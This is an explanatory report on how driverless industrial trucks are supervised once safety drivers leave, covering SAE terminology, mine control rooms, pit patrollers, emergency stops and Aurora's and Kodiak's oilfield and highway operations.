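# Supervising driverless industrial vehicles: remote monitoring, intervention and the economics of removing the safety driver

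## What did the safety driver do, and who does it now?

Driverless industrial vehicles are trucks and other heavy machines that carry ore, sand or freight with nobody aboard who could take the controls. Aurora Innovation, a developer of automated driving systems, runs some of them on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Its tractors haul freight for paying customers with both front seats empty, as Lockridge (2026) reported in July in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting that one driverless truck on that highway let cars merge and another changed lanes to leave more room for a truck stopped on the shoulder. Neither honked, because the trucks cannot sound their horns autonomously. If a tyre bursts, Aurora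 sends a team member to the truck, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026).

Developers normally test such a truck with a safety driver on board, who watches the automated system and must take the controls when it errs. The safety driver also does most of a truck driver's non-driving work. When the safety driver leaves, some of this work passes to software, some to people in an operations centre (where a company monitors, assists and dispatches its fleet) and some to mechanics who drive out to the vehicle, while some is no longer done.

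### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International. It starts from the driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, planning manoeuvres, signalling, and sounding the horn. Choosing the destination and departure time is not part of this task.

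An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that can together perform that whole task on a sustained basis. It may do so only within an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions its designers built it for, such as certain roads, weather, speeds or times of day. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a fenced-off sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and only along specified roads.

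A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state to which a person or the system brings the vehicle when the trip cannot or should not continue. This may be a stop on the shoulder, a stop in the lane, or in some cases a return to the depot. SAE's six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, turn partly on who has to achieve it. A Level 3 system can ask a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself, which is why a truck with nobody in it needs Level 4 at the least. (Level 5 is the same without the limits of a design domain.)

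Two more terms describe help from a distance. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that meets a situation it cannot manage, while the vehicle's own system still does all the driving. In SAE's example, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant recognises the object through the vehicle's cameras as an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In *remote driving*, the person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the system.

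Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software, which they divide into stages that sense, plan and act. If the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the system can still check it or plan again, and the operator is assisting. If it goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the operator is driving. Because the test doesn't depend on the equipment, someone who turns a steering wheel in the operations centre only to indicate how the vehicle should interpret an object is still assisting.

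*Remote monitoring* means watching a vehicle's data and camera feeds without influencing its motion. Shi and colleagues treat it as a precondition for the other two activities rather than a separate kind of help. A *remote operator* is anyone who does any of the three.

### Safety driver, observer and empty cab

A "driverless" vehicle can still have people in it. J3016 uses "driverless operation" for a vehicle that is empty or whose occupants are neither driving nor standing by to take over. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that when Aurora made its first "driver-out" commercial trip in 2025, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, rode in the back seat.

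The cab may hold a safety driver, an *observer* or no one. A safety driver has to intervene when the system errs, but an observer is not expected to drive or intervene while the system is driving.

In the middle case, accounts differ on what the person in the cab does. Less than three weeks after Aurora's launch, PACCAR, the manufacturer of its trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat because of "certain prototype parts" in the base vehicle, as Aurora put it in a statement quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking. Aurora agreed and moved its observer from the back seat to the front. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that this person would be able to intervene if needed. Aurora's own statement, *updating our driverless operations*, said that the observer would not operate the vehicle and that its automated driving system, the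 Aurora Driver, remained responsible for every driving task, including pulling over.

Both accounts can be right. A licensed truck driver sitting behind the steering wheel can grab it. But J3016 defines a person's role by what the system is designed to require of them, regardless of what they actually do. It classes the occupant of the driver's seat as a passenger while a Level 4 system is engaged, so by its definition the truck was driverless even though somebody was at the wheel.

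The label has legal consequences too. US rules cap a trucker's driving at 11 hours in a shift, and the run of roughly 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix takes about 15. In Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), an Aurora spokesperson argued that driving-time limits do not apply to observers, even though they hold commercial licences, because the Aurora Driver does all the driving. On that reading, a truck with an observer aboard can make the whole trip without stopping for the rest that a lone safety driver would have to take.

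Companies do not use the term "observer" consistently. Aurora sometimes puts a roadside-assistance specialist in the rear seat of its newest trucks, and its spokeswoman told Transport Topics that these employees are not observers. Kodiak, another developer, uses "safety observer" for someone who might take control, which in effect makes that person a safety driver. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak's trucks are completing the Interstate 45 run without the observer taking control, and that the company plans to remove this person by the end of 2026.

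Lockridge gives Aurora's total as nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. An observer was probably aboard for most of them, because Aurora did not announce trucks that need no one in the cab until July. The total may well be good evidence that the system drove competently, but it is weaker evidence about breakdowns and roadside encounters, where a person in the cab could help without touching the wheel.

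### What the person in the cab does

The safety driver's most urgent job is to catch the automated system's mistakes. If the system misreads a lane marking and drifts towards a barrier, an attentive driver has a second or two to notice and steer back. When the cab is empty, this job falls to the onboard system, which under J3016 monitors its own performance at Levels 3 to 5. Some failures are fairly straightforward to handle. If a computing module fails, for example, a Level 4 system can switch to a spare and stop the vehicle.

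But if the system misjudges a scene without detecting any uncertainty, nothing prompts it to stop or call for help. Remote assistance normally begins with a request from the vehicle, so it does not cover these errors. Shi and colleagues also allow for an operator who notices a problem while monitoring and steps in unasked, but this requires somebody to be watching that truck at that moment. Developers rely mainly on finding such errors before they remove the safety driver. Aurora cites nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests in its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In effect, the company moves the work of catching these errors from the road to the test programme, and nobody is in the cab to catch any that the tests miss.

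Ambiguous situations usually leave more time to respond. Roadworks may have appeared overnight, or a police officer may be waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. A person in the cab looks, perhaps exchanges a gesture with the officer, and drives on. An automated system can handle the situations its designers prepared it for. In others, it can slow down or stop and ask a remote operator for help. In one of SAE's examples, the operator supplies a new path around the construction. The truck may have to wait where it stopped, losing some minutes that a driver would not have lost.

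People in cabs also notice faults in the vehicle. SAE International gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that pulls a vehicle to the left under braking. With a driver-support system, the human feels the pull and corrects it. Level 4 requires the system to detect the deviation, correct it and continue in a reduced mode until it can stop safely, but this requirement doesn't prove that a particular truck can do so. It also covers only faults that affect the driving. A trucker may smell a hot wheel bearing or see in the mirror that a tarpaulin has come loose, while software can detect these problems only if the truck has sensors for them. Humans miss faults too, and SAE does not expect even an alert occupant to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

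US rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway shoulder, such as after a breakdown, to set out warning triangles around it. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck safety, granted a five-year exemption. According to Financial Express, it lets companies running Level 4 trucks use cab-mounted beacons instead, once they have notified the agency. The agency judged that the beacons would likely be at least as safe. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports heavy opposition from the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and from truck safety groups, one of which objected to how little information regulators had about the technology. Triangles stand along the road, some of them well behind the truck, while a beacon stays on the cab, so whether it is as safe depends on how far away other motorists notice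 the light and understand it.

Emergency crews who reach a driverless truck have no driver to talk to. Texas requires companies that haul goods without a human driver to file an emergency-response plan explaining how police, fire and ambulance crews can contact the vehicle's support team, get the truck off the road and arrange a tow. Lockridge reports that Aurora is arranging for the breakdown services that conventional fleets use to repair its trucks too, starting later in 2026.

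Who now does each of the safety driver's jobs depends largely on how quickly it must be done. The vehicle itself handles anything that must happen within seconds, a remote operator can answer questions that can wait a minute or so, and physical work waits for a field crew.

| Job of the person in the cab | Who or what does it when the cab is empty | What may go undone |
|---|---|---|
| Brake or steer within seconds when the system errs | Onboard system | Errors that the system does not recognise: nobody |
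| Bring a failing truck to a safe stop | Onboard system | Moving the truck afterwards, if it cannot continue: waits for a field crew |
| Make sense of roadworks, odd objects or hand signals | Onboard system first, then a remote operator | Quick resolution while the truck keeps rolling |
| Sound the horn at another motorist | Nobody, on the Interstate 45 trucks described above | The warning itself |
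| Feel, hear or smell a mechanical fault | Onboard system, where it has a suitable sensor | Faults that no sensor covers: nobody until the next inspection |
| Inspect the truck and its load | Field crew, before departure | Checks during the trip |
| Warn traffic about a stopped truck | Onboard system, through cab-mounted beacons | Warning devices set out along the road |
| Talk to police and emergency crews | Remote operator | Help from somebody on the spot, until a field crew arrives |
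| Change a tyre or make a small repair | Field crew, which the company sends out | Immediate repair |

### Why closed sites came before public roads

A closed site is a mine, quarry, port, yard or private road network whose owner controls who enters. J3016 covers publicly accessible roads, so a mine's haul road is outside its formal scope, but its distinctions are just as useful there. On a highway, a driverless system has to cope with whatever the public does. A mine owner can also change the surroundings to suit the system, by keeping untrained people out of the area where the trucks run, setting speed limits for every vehicle, and teaching everyone who enters how a driverless truck behaves and who gives way.

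This makes several of the jobs in the table easier or removes them. No stranger cuts in front of the truck, and the mechanics already work on the site. Stopping is also simpler than on an interstate, where a truck halted in a lane obstructs traffic moving at 70 miles an hour. A haul truck that halts in its lane holds up production, but the control room can close that stretch of road. The owner's control still depends on people following the rules, and a closed site has workers and other vehicles in it.

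On an earnings call in 2026, PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company had no plans at that point to take the driver out. Yet Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now* (2026) reports that PACCAR's Peterbilt trucks, fitted with Kodiak's system, already run with empty cabs on private roads in the Permian Basin, the oil region of Texas and New Mexico. This fits the view that the kind of road matters a good deal to whether a company will remove the driver, though the comparison is imperfect because Kodiak's system and Aurora's are different products.

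The history follows the same order. Komatsu, a maker of mining equipment, tested five driverless haul trucks at a Chilean copper mine in 2005. Its first working fleet started at Gabriela Mistral, another Chilean copper mine, in 2007 or 2008 (accounts differ). By the middle of 2014, Rio Tinto's driverless trucks in Australia had hauled 200 million tonnes. Public roads took much longer. The developer TuSimple sent a truck 80 miles through Arizona with nobody aboard in December 2021, but regular service did not follow. Kodiak began commercial driverless hauling in December 2024, on private roads in West Texas. Aurora's highway freight service started in the spring of 2025, but an observer was soon back in the front seat. Its trucks designed to run with no one in the cab followed in July 2026.

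## How are driverless vehicles supervised in mines, quarries, ports and yards?

Large open-pit mines have the longest experience with driverless trucks, and some of their fleets now have hundreds. In April 2026, Komatsu (2026) announced that it had commissioned its 1,000th driverless "ultra-class" truck, the largest class of haul truck, at Nevada Gold Mines in the United States, though some of the 1,000 may no longer be in service. Caterpillar, its main competitor, estimated in 2022 that more than 550 trucks used its driverless system, according to Construction Briefing's *Autonomous milestone for Caterpillar*. Rio Tinto has the largest fleet of any mining company, with over 400 trucks in the Pilbara, an iron ore region of Western Australia, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Fortescue extends autonomous mining truck agreement with Caterpillar*. BHP runs 33 driverless trucks and 11 driverless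 drills in one pit of its Escondida copper mine in Chile, according to Mining Digital's *A Look at Mining Giant BHP's Performance in H2 2025*.

Judging by mining companies' job advertisements, the people who supervise these trucks spend only part of their time helping a truck out of trouble. Much of their work is controlling the traffic and the ground around the trucks so that fewer problems arise.

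### How the system controls traffic

An *autonomous haulage system* consists of trucks, each with its own automated driving system, and central software that directs them over the mine's radio network. Komatsu sells one called FrontRunner, and Caterpillar sells MineStar Command for hauling. The software works from a digital map of the pit. It assigns each truck a destination and route, then gives it permission to use the road one stretch at a time. The truck steers, brakes and detects obstacles by itself, but it has to stop at the end of its stretch unless the software has released the next one. The mine sets priorities in advance for which truck goes first at an intersection, so neither truck has to predict what the other will do.

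The software can keep vehicles apart only if it has their positions, so every staffed vehicle in the zone needs a device that reports where it is. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a reporter's tour of Greater Nammuldi, a Rio Tinto mine with more than 50 driverless trucks, in a company vehicle with high-accuracy GPS. Before the vehicle entered the gated zone, its occupants logged on to the system and a controller confirmed over the radio that it was visible. The system then drew a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and the trucks slowed or stopped to stay clear of it. A screen in the cabin showed nearby vehicles and "permission lines" that marked where each driverless truck was about to go. The reporter was alarmed when a truck came towards the vehicle from a side road, but the lines already showed that it would turn.

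This protection does not cover people who get out of an equipped vehicle, and a vehicle without the device needs an escort. The map can also differ from the road. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the Western Australian safety regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a collision between a driverless truck and a water cart at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. The water cart's driver did not know that the oncoming truck was about to turn there.

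Mines therefore carefully control who enters. The best-known guidance is *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice that the Department of Mines and Petroleum, the state's regulator at the time, developed with mine operators and equipment makers. *Trust and Safety* (2021) quotes mine operators in Canada's oil sands calling it "the Bible for safe operations of autonomous equipment". The Department recommends controlled entry and exit points, signs and perimeter protection. It also asks mines to consider separate roads for light vehicles, which would prevent many encounters.

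A truly empty zone is not practical, because the trucks need a lot of other machinery around them. BHP expected to convert 41 haul trucks and about 180 other pieces of equipment at its South Flank iron ore mine (Decena, 2022), which is more than four other machines for every truck. Most of the 180 were presumably machines such as diggers, graders and light vehicles, which kept their drivers but needed equipment to work beside driverless trucks.

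### One load, from shovel to dump and back

Practice differs between mines, and the cycle below combines what several of the companies describe.

In a mine, central software sends each empty truck to a shovel without human help. A remote operator, known in the industry as a *controller*, looks after the fleet, following the haul cycles on a screen and stepping in when something holds them up. *Mine Controller*, a 2026 job advertisement from Hancock Iron Ore, also lists letting authorised people and vehicles into the zone among the controller's duties, with 12-hour shifts by day and night.

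Controllers can command a truck to start, stop or take a different route, and they talk by radio to the people in the pit, but they do not steer. The Department of Mines and Petroleum requires a mine to report an incident if a truck fails to stop when the control room commands it to, or starts moving before the "all clear" is in place, but not if a truck fails to start. In the terms of SAE International's standard, the controller therefore combines remote monitoring with dispatching and some remote assistance, but does no remote driving.

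Controllers may work at the mine or far from it. Rio Tinto's controllers work in an operations centre near Perth airport, about 1,500 kilometres from the Pilbara. In 2026 the company advertised for a supervisor to lead up to 20 controllers there, coordinate with people on site and respond to exceptions. The controllers can't see the roads directly, so they depend on data from the machines and on what people in the pit tell them.

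The shovel operator watches the truck directly and sets the *spot point*, the place where the truck should stop for loading. This point moves as the digging advances, and the operator knows best where the next bucket will swing. According to Caterpillar's *Cat Command for Hauling*, accurate spot points shorten the time between one truck leaving and the next being in position. The truck reverses in, the operator fills it, and the central software sends it to a dump or to the crusher, which breaks up the ore.

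On the haul road, the truck is mostly out of anyone's direct sight. It keeps to the speed limit, queues behind slower vehicles and takes its turn at intersections. Lasers and radars at the front and rear detect obstacles. If a rock falls off one truck, the next should detect it and stop. At the time of the BBC visit, Rio Tinto's centre had about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks, so a controller who divided an hour equally among them would have less than two and a half minutes for each. In practice, controllers respond to alarms and calls, and give very little attention to a truck that is running normally.

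Some stops are unnecessary. The BBC's reporter saw a couple of trucks halt simply because the road was rough. From Perth, such a stop may look much like one for a real rock, so somebody has to check. At Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine, the *pit patroller* does this, and can move the rock or report that there isn't one. The patroller is a field technician who drives around the zone and whom the company calls "The Eyes of the Pit". Rio Tinto's *Pit Patroller*, a job advertisement from July 2026, lists duties that include attending trucks that have developed a fault or detected an obstacle, and correcting the problem.

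Sending someone to restart a truck takes longer than restarting it remotely from Perth, but the Department of Mines and Petroleum lists restarting a vehicle remotely "from a position without appropriate situational awareness" among the risks that a mine should consider. Situational awareness means knowing what is around a vehicle, why it matters and what is likely to happen next. A remote controller may not know, for example, that somebody is kneeling beside a wheel, out of view of the cameras. The Department doesn't forbid remote restarts, so a mine can allow them where the controller has good enough information. It also lists approaching a failed truck as a risk, because the patroller must be sure that the truck will not move off.

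At the dump, the truck reverses towards an edge and tips its load. No shovel operator positions it here, though a bulldozer driver may be working nearby. Caterpillar says that the truck's sensors let it tip safely at the edge with less help from other machines. The patroller checks the height of the windrows, the banks of earth that mark an edge, and also surveys the dumps and closes off those not in use. Once the truck is empty, the software sends it back to a shovel, or to the fuel bay or parking area if it needs to stop.

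Weather can disrupt any part of this cycle. Driverless trucks have lost traction on wet roads, so Rio Tinto's patrollers report slippery and dusty conditions to the controllers. Water trucks have to spray the roads all day to keep dust down, which adds traffic. Global Mining Review's *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1000 ultra class autonomous haul trucks* describes driverless water trucks as a way to reduce how often driverless trucks meet manually driven equipment, and Rio Tinto was testing one at Greater Nammuldi.

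### Keeping the map true

Someone has to keep the digital map matched to the pit, because driverless trucks take their routes from the map, and digging and blasting change the pit all the time. A human driver who finds that a bank of earth has moved since yesterday steers around it, whereas a driverless truck may detect the bank and stop.

Fortescue, another iron ore company, advertises for pit technicians to do this at its Cloudbreak mine. They survey the ground, update the virtual model of the mine and, as conditions change, redraw the areas where driverless machines may operate. They also represent the control room in the field. At Gudai-Darri the patroller does similar work, paying particular attention to the fixed routes to the crusher, fuel bay and parking areas.

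This is also supervision, although it takes place before the truck arrives. A late or mistaken survey can send every truck on that road to the wrong place, whereas a tired driver endangers one truck and whatever is near it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists failure to update survey plans among the human errors that could lead a truck into an area where it should not be. The mining contractor Thiess wants its pit technicians to have "Trust (but not over-reliance) in technology", a demanding requirement for a job it describes as entry-level.

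The ratio of 25 trucks to a controller excludes the patrollers, the technicians and the shovel operators, who each watch part of every cycle. A mine with no drivers in its haul trucks can still have a person near the truck at several points on each trip.

### Emergency stops

People who work among the trucks also need a way to stop them without going through the controller. At Greater Nammuldi, every vehicle has a large red button that can stop the system. Caterpillar supplies a hand-held transmitter called an A-Stop, and its *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012) requires everyone working in the zone to carry one at all times.

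Pressing the stop button sends a radio signal to every driverless truck within range, and each truck that receives it immediately begins a controlled stop. The signal bypasses the central software, so the button works even when that software has lost contact with the truck. Each truck has two receivers on separate circuits in case one fails. The truck tests the equipment periodically and reports any fault to the control room. Workers can also test their transmitters by holding down a button and listening for the truck's horn.

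Caterpillar gave the device's range as about 300 metres in 2012, while its current specifications list a transmission range of more than 180 metres. At 50 kilometres an hour, a truck covers 180 metres in about 13 seconds, and it needs part of that distance to stop, so the device is most useful to somebody who has already noticed the truck. It can't halt the whole mine, because trucks beyond its range keep driving.

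Restarting a stopped truck takes both the person who stopped it and the control room. The transmitter keeps sending the stop signal until its holder resets it, and the holder must then send a separate "clear" signal. If three people pressed their buttons, all three must send a clear. The truck then waits for the control room to assign a new task rather than resuming its old one. Under the 2012 instruction, a controller in a distant city cannot cancel a stop on behalf of someone in the pit. Dividing responsibility this way seems sensible, because the person on the ground knows whether the danger has passed and the controller knows what the rest of the fleet is doing.

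For larger emergencies, the Department of Mines and Petroleum wants procedures that can isolate all or part of the zone and shut down the equipment in it. Rescue crews need to understand these controls before they go in. A member of the haulage team should brief them and may have to escort them to the scene. The Department's code does not apply to remote operations centres, from which Rio Tinto and Hancock Iron Ore now supervise their trucks.

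### A small quarry: Brønnøy Kalk

Not every site needs a control room of this size. At Brønnøy Kalk's limestone quarry in Velfjord, Norway, seven driverless Volvo FH heavy road trucks carry the stone to a crusher. Their five-kilometre route has steep slopes and long, dark tunnels. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which develops the system, began work there in 2018. On 31 August 2023 it announced that the trucks had run without safety drivers (Osborne, 2023, *Volvo self-driving trucks operate without safety drivers at commercial mine*).

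Volvo Group's *Volvo Autonomous Solutions removes safety driver at Brönnöy Kalk* presents the removal as an industry first. That is hard to accept as stated, since Komatsu's haul trucks had been working without drivers in Chile for some 15 years. The combination of a small fleet, road-type trucks and tunnels is more unusual. Caterpillar's and Rio Tinto's systems rely heavily on satellite positioning, which does not work inside a tunnel, so the Brönnöy trucks need another way to locate themselves there.

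Supervision is simpler too. The operator of the wheel loader that fills the trucks uses a touchscreen to control the operation and coordinate both loading and transport, according to Maintworld's *Volvo's Autonomous Trucks Operate Without Drivers in Norwegian Mine*. One person does work that a large mine divides between the shovel operator and the controller. With seven trucks on one route, there is little traffic to manage, and the loader operator sees each truck on every trip. This would be much harder in a pit with several shovels and dozens of trucks, where no operator can see the whole cycle and loading already fills the working day.

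Truckinginfo reports that Brønnøy Kalk buys transport capacity for its quarry from Volvo rather than buying the trucks, and that Volvo's service includes software, site infrastructure, training and operations. Volvo's staff may therefore do some of the supervision, so the ratio of seven trucks to one loader operator is a poor measure of how many people the system needs.

Maintworld reports that the trucks have logged more than 220,000 kilometres and one million tonnes of limestone. That distance is roughly 22,000 round trips on a five-kilometre route. The figures do not separate trips made before and after the safety drivers left, but they show that the trucks are well past the demonstration stage.

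Quarries are also beginning to buy systems developed for large mines. In May 2026 the lime and limestone producer Carmeuse (2026) announced an agreement to put Caterpillar's haulage system on its trucks at a quarry on Drummond Island in Michigan. If the system works at the scale of a quarry, quarries could choose between the traffic control used in large mines and a lighter arrangement like Brønnøy's.

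### Ports and yards

Ports and freight yards can use many of the same measures as mines, including the gate, the locating devices, the central traffic software and the emergency stops. Distances are usually shorter than in a mine, so a technician can reach a stopped vehicle sooner.

Visiting vehicles are harder to manage. A mine can turn away or escort a vehicle that has no locating device, but a container port has to exchange freight with outside trucks and cannot escort each of them. If the port keeps those trucks out of the driverless area and hands over containers at the boundary, it can supervise its own vehicles much as a mine does. Otherwise, it needs driverless vehicles that can cope with traffic the central software cannot track, and its remote operators will probably face more of the odd situations that arise on public roads.

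Some port machinery is easier to supervise than a truck because it runs on rails and cannot veer into another lane. This includes much of the equipment for handling bulk ore. The Western Australian code excludes such machines, as it does trains, because they move on fixed infrastructure. The BBC reports that Rio Tinto's staff in Perth remotely control equipment at the company's ports.

### What the site supplies that a public road does not

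A driverless truck in a mine relies on the site's systems for several tasks that it would have to do itself on a highway. The most important is probably supplying the positions of other vehicles, which lets the central software hold a truck back before it comes within sight of another vehicle. Cars on a highway do not report their positions to a freight truck, so the truck has to detect them with its own sensors.

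The site operator also adapts its roads to its trucks. WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a code of practice updated in August 2026, covers how mines should design and maintain haul roads. If trucks keep stopping at the same rough patch, the mine can send a grader to smooth it and a technician to correct the map, perhaps on the same shift. A trucking company can't order repairs to an interstate, though it can report a bad stretch to the highway authority and route its trucks another way.

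A mine can also build its own radio network, whereas highway operators depend largely on networks that telephone companies built for their own customers. The Department of Mines and Petroleum advises mines to plan for delays, lost data, spare capacity and trucks passing from one transmitter to the next. When coverage is poor in a new part of the pit, the mine can install another transmitter before it sends trucks there.

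When a truck stops at Gudai-Darri, a patroller is already inside the zone, knows the road, and can speak directly to the controller who sent the truck there. By contrast, a truck that stops on the highway halfway between Dallas and Houston is about 120 miles from either city.

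## How are driverless trucks supervised in oilfields and on highways?

Driverless trucks in oilfields and on highways run without the central traffic control that a mine provides, so their supervisors depend on what each truck's own sensors detect.

Few driverless trucks operate in oilfields or on highways yet. By the latest counts, from autumn 2026, Kodiak had delivered 37 and Aurora had about 30, while Rio Tinto alone has more than 400 driverless haul trucks. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, which publish much more about their fleets than about the people who monitor the trucks.

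### Sand trucks in the Permian Basin

Atlas Energy Solutions supplies the sand that oil companies pump into wells to hold open cracks in the rock. A 42-mile conveyor, the Dune Express, carries the sand across part of the Permian Basin, and trucks take it from there to the wells. In December 2024 Atlas began using two trucks with Kodiak's automated driving system and nobody aboard, according to Bigelow's article on Kodiak's website, *America needs autonomous trucks. Here's why*. Atlas owns and operates the trucks, and Kodiak supplies the driving system as a service.

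Atlas had 28 driverless trucks on 15 routes at the end of March 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Atlas Expands Kodiak Driverless Truck Fleet in Permian Basin* (2026). Kodiak AI (2026) reported 35 customer-owned driverless trucks at the end of June in its second-quarter results. Its chief executive, Don Burnette, said on the third-quarter earnings call that Kodiak had delivered 37 by the end of September (NewsBreak, *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Atlas probably has all or nearly all of them, and the two companies plan to reach 100 by the middle of 2027. They call this the world's largest fleet of driverless heavy trucks, which is true only if mining trucks are excluded.

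The trucks run on private roads, and the companies expect to start on public ones in early 2027 if regulators approve. Private roads in oilfields are much more open than those in mines. TruckNews' *The sophistication of autonomous driving in the Permian Basin* reports that Lauren Harper, Kodiak's chief of staff, said in a June 2026 webinar that anyone could rent a car and drive there. She described narrow two-way roads with no lane lines and with ditches instead of shoulders, where trucks pass very close to each other and cows and people turn up. Harper was arguing that outsiders underestimate the work, so she had a reason to stress the difficulties, but a Kodiak photograph published by Heavy Duty Trucking does show one of the trucks sharing an oilfield road with ordinary traffic.

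Harper also said that the roads change too often for a detailed map, so the truck has to use its sensors to work out where it can drive. Because of the ditches, a truck that has to stop may have nowhere to pull over and may block the road.

Atlas and Kodiak divide the supervision. Atlas dispatches the trucks, fitting them into the same schedules and queues as its trucks with drivers. Employees in Kodiak's remote command centre can watch the trucks, and field crews service them when needed. Bigelow doesn't say how large the command centre or the crews are. In a large mine, one controller both dispatches and monitors the trucks. Here, Kodiak's staff may know why a truck has stopped while Atlas's dispatchers know which well is waiting for its sand, so the two companies have to keep talking.

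A company could truthfully say that its staff look after 37 trucks when only about eight are usually working, as Kodiak's figures for paid driverless hours suggest. In its first-quarter results, Kodiak AI (2026) reported a total of more than 23,500 hours since the service began. (Heavy Duty Trucking and Awan (2026), in *Atlas Energy Solutions expands Kodiak autonomous trucking fleet*, attribute all of these hours to the first quarter alone.) The total passed 40,000 by the end of June and 58,000 by the end of September. Some 18,000 hours in three months is an average of about eight trucks in paid operation at any moment, from a fleet of more than 35. The fleet is busier on some days, such as 20 July, when it delivered 176 loads, or about five per truck.

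Load counts are less useful. Kodiak had hauled more than 15,600 loads by the end of March, while Atlas's driverless trucks had made only about 7,000 deliveries. Presumably most of the other loads were hauled with somebody in the cab.

Until the summer of 2026, the driverless trucks worked from one loading point at a time. They now work from two at once, about 90 minutes apart, according to Awan. A command centre can watch trucks at both places equally well, but unless each place has its own field crew, some stopped trucks will wait an hour and a half for help. Adding a location may therefore require more field staff even if it requires no more remote operators.

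Kodiak has not yet taken people out of its highway trucks. It has delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years, all with a "safety observer" aboard, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*. Burnette said Kodiak planned to start a daily service for IKEA by the end of 2026, with five trucks and nobody in the cab, on 219 miles of the route between Dallas and Houston. Although Kodiak had run driverless trucks in the oilfield for nearly two years, he said it still had to finish assessing risks specific to highways and verifying its main and backup control systems.

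### Aurora's highway trucks

Aurora's trucks use public highways and surface streets. In February 2026 Aurora listed driverless routes linking Dallas with Houston and Laredo, Fort Worth with El Paso and Phoenix, and El Paso with Phoenix. The company says this makes ten routes, apparently counting each direction separately. It also announced that its trucks could drive themselves in rain, fog and heavy wind. Bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025.

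Aurora also hauls sand in the Permian Basin, for Detmar Logistics, but its trucks there are meant for public roads. In February those deliveries were still "supervised", which in this industry normally means with a safety driver. Kodiak's trucks were hauling sand in the same region with no one in the cab, but on private roads.

In October 2025 Aurora had five driverless trucks in regular service, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). A year later it had 30, according to Financial Express, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some of the 30 may still carry an observer, since PACCAR asked for one in its tractors. Aurora planned to run a separate fleet, based on International's LT tractor, without observers, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*.

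Aurora's target of 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026 looks optimistic. Land Line reports that in late October Aurora had more than 20 further trucks built and about to join the fleet, and expected to reach 20 trucks a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate would add 80 trucks, for a total of around 130, so Aurora would have to add about 70 more in November. Supply delays and quality checks had already slowed assembly for a time, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

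The trucks have also driven less without a safety driver than one would expect from a fleet of 30. Aurora reported more than 500,000 driverless miles by 8 October, up from nearly 440,000 at the end of June. If the October total was not far above 500,000, the whole fleet averaged roughly 600 driverless miles a day in between, which one truck could cover in about ten hours. Most of the trucks must have joined late or spent little of the summer running without a safety driver. Aurora's remote staff have therefore had much less driverless operation to support than Kodiak's.

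The fullest public account of that staff is Aurora's reply to Edward Markey, a US senator who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote operators. The Office of Senator Markey argues that remote assistance needs far stricter safeguards when a vehicle has no safety driver than when a person is behind the wheel. Gerardo Interiano, who heads Aurora's government relations, replied on 17 February. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's remote assistance specialists are all its own employees and work in Coppell, near Dallas, and in Pittsburgh.

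The specialists respond when a truck sends a request, for example at an unusual road closure. They give information or advice, and the automated driving system acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. Kodiak has a remote driving function, but Aurora's specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. Interiano said this also protects against hackers, because an intruder cannot use a control that doesn't exist. An intruder could still send the truck a false suggestion, and safety would then depend on the onboard system rejecting it.

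In an older explanation of why it uses remote advice instead of remote steering, Aurora argued that a fast connection is hard to achieve and even harder to maintain. A remote driver also sees less than someone in the cab and cannot feel the vehicle move. Delay matters less for advice than for steering, so Aurora's design is less demanding for both the network and the person.

Aurora's specialists need an ordinary US driver's licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record, and they must pass a drug and alcohol screening. They do not need a commercial licence, although Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold one. Aurora trains specialists through coursework, shadowing and supervised practice, and assesses their skills. These requirements seem reasonable for someone who interprets a scene and never handles an 80,000-pound truck, but former truck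 drivers may be better at judging, say, whether a trailer will clear a tight detour.

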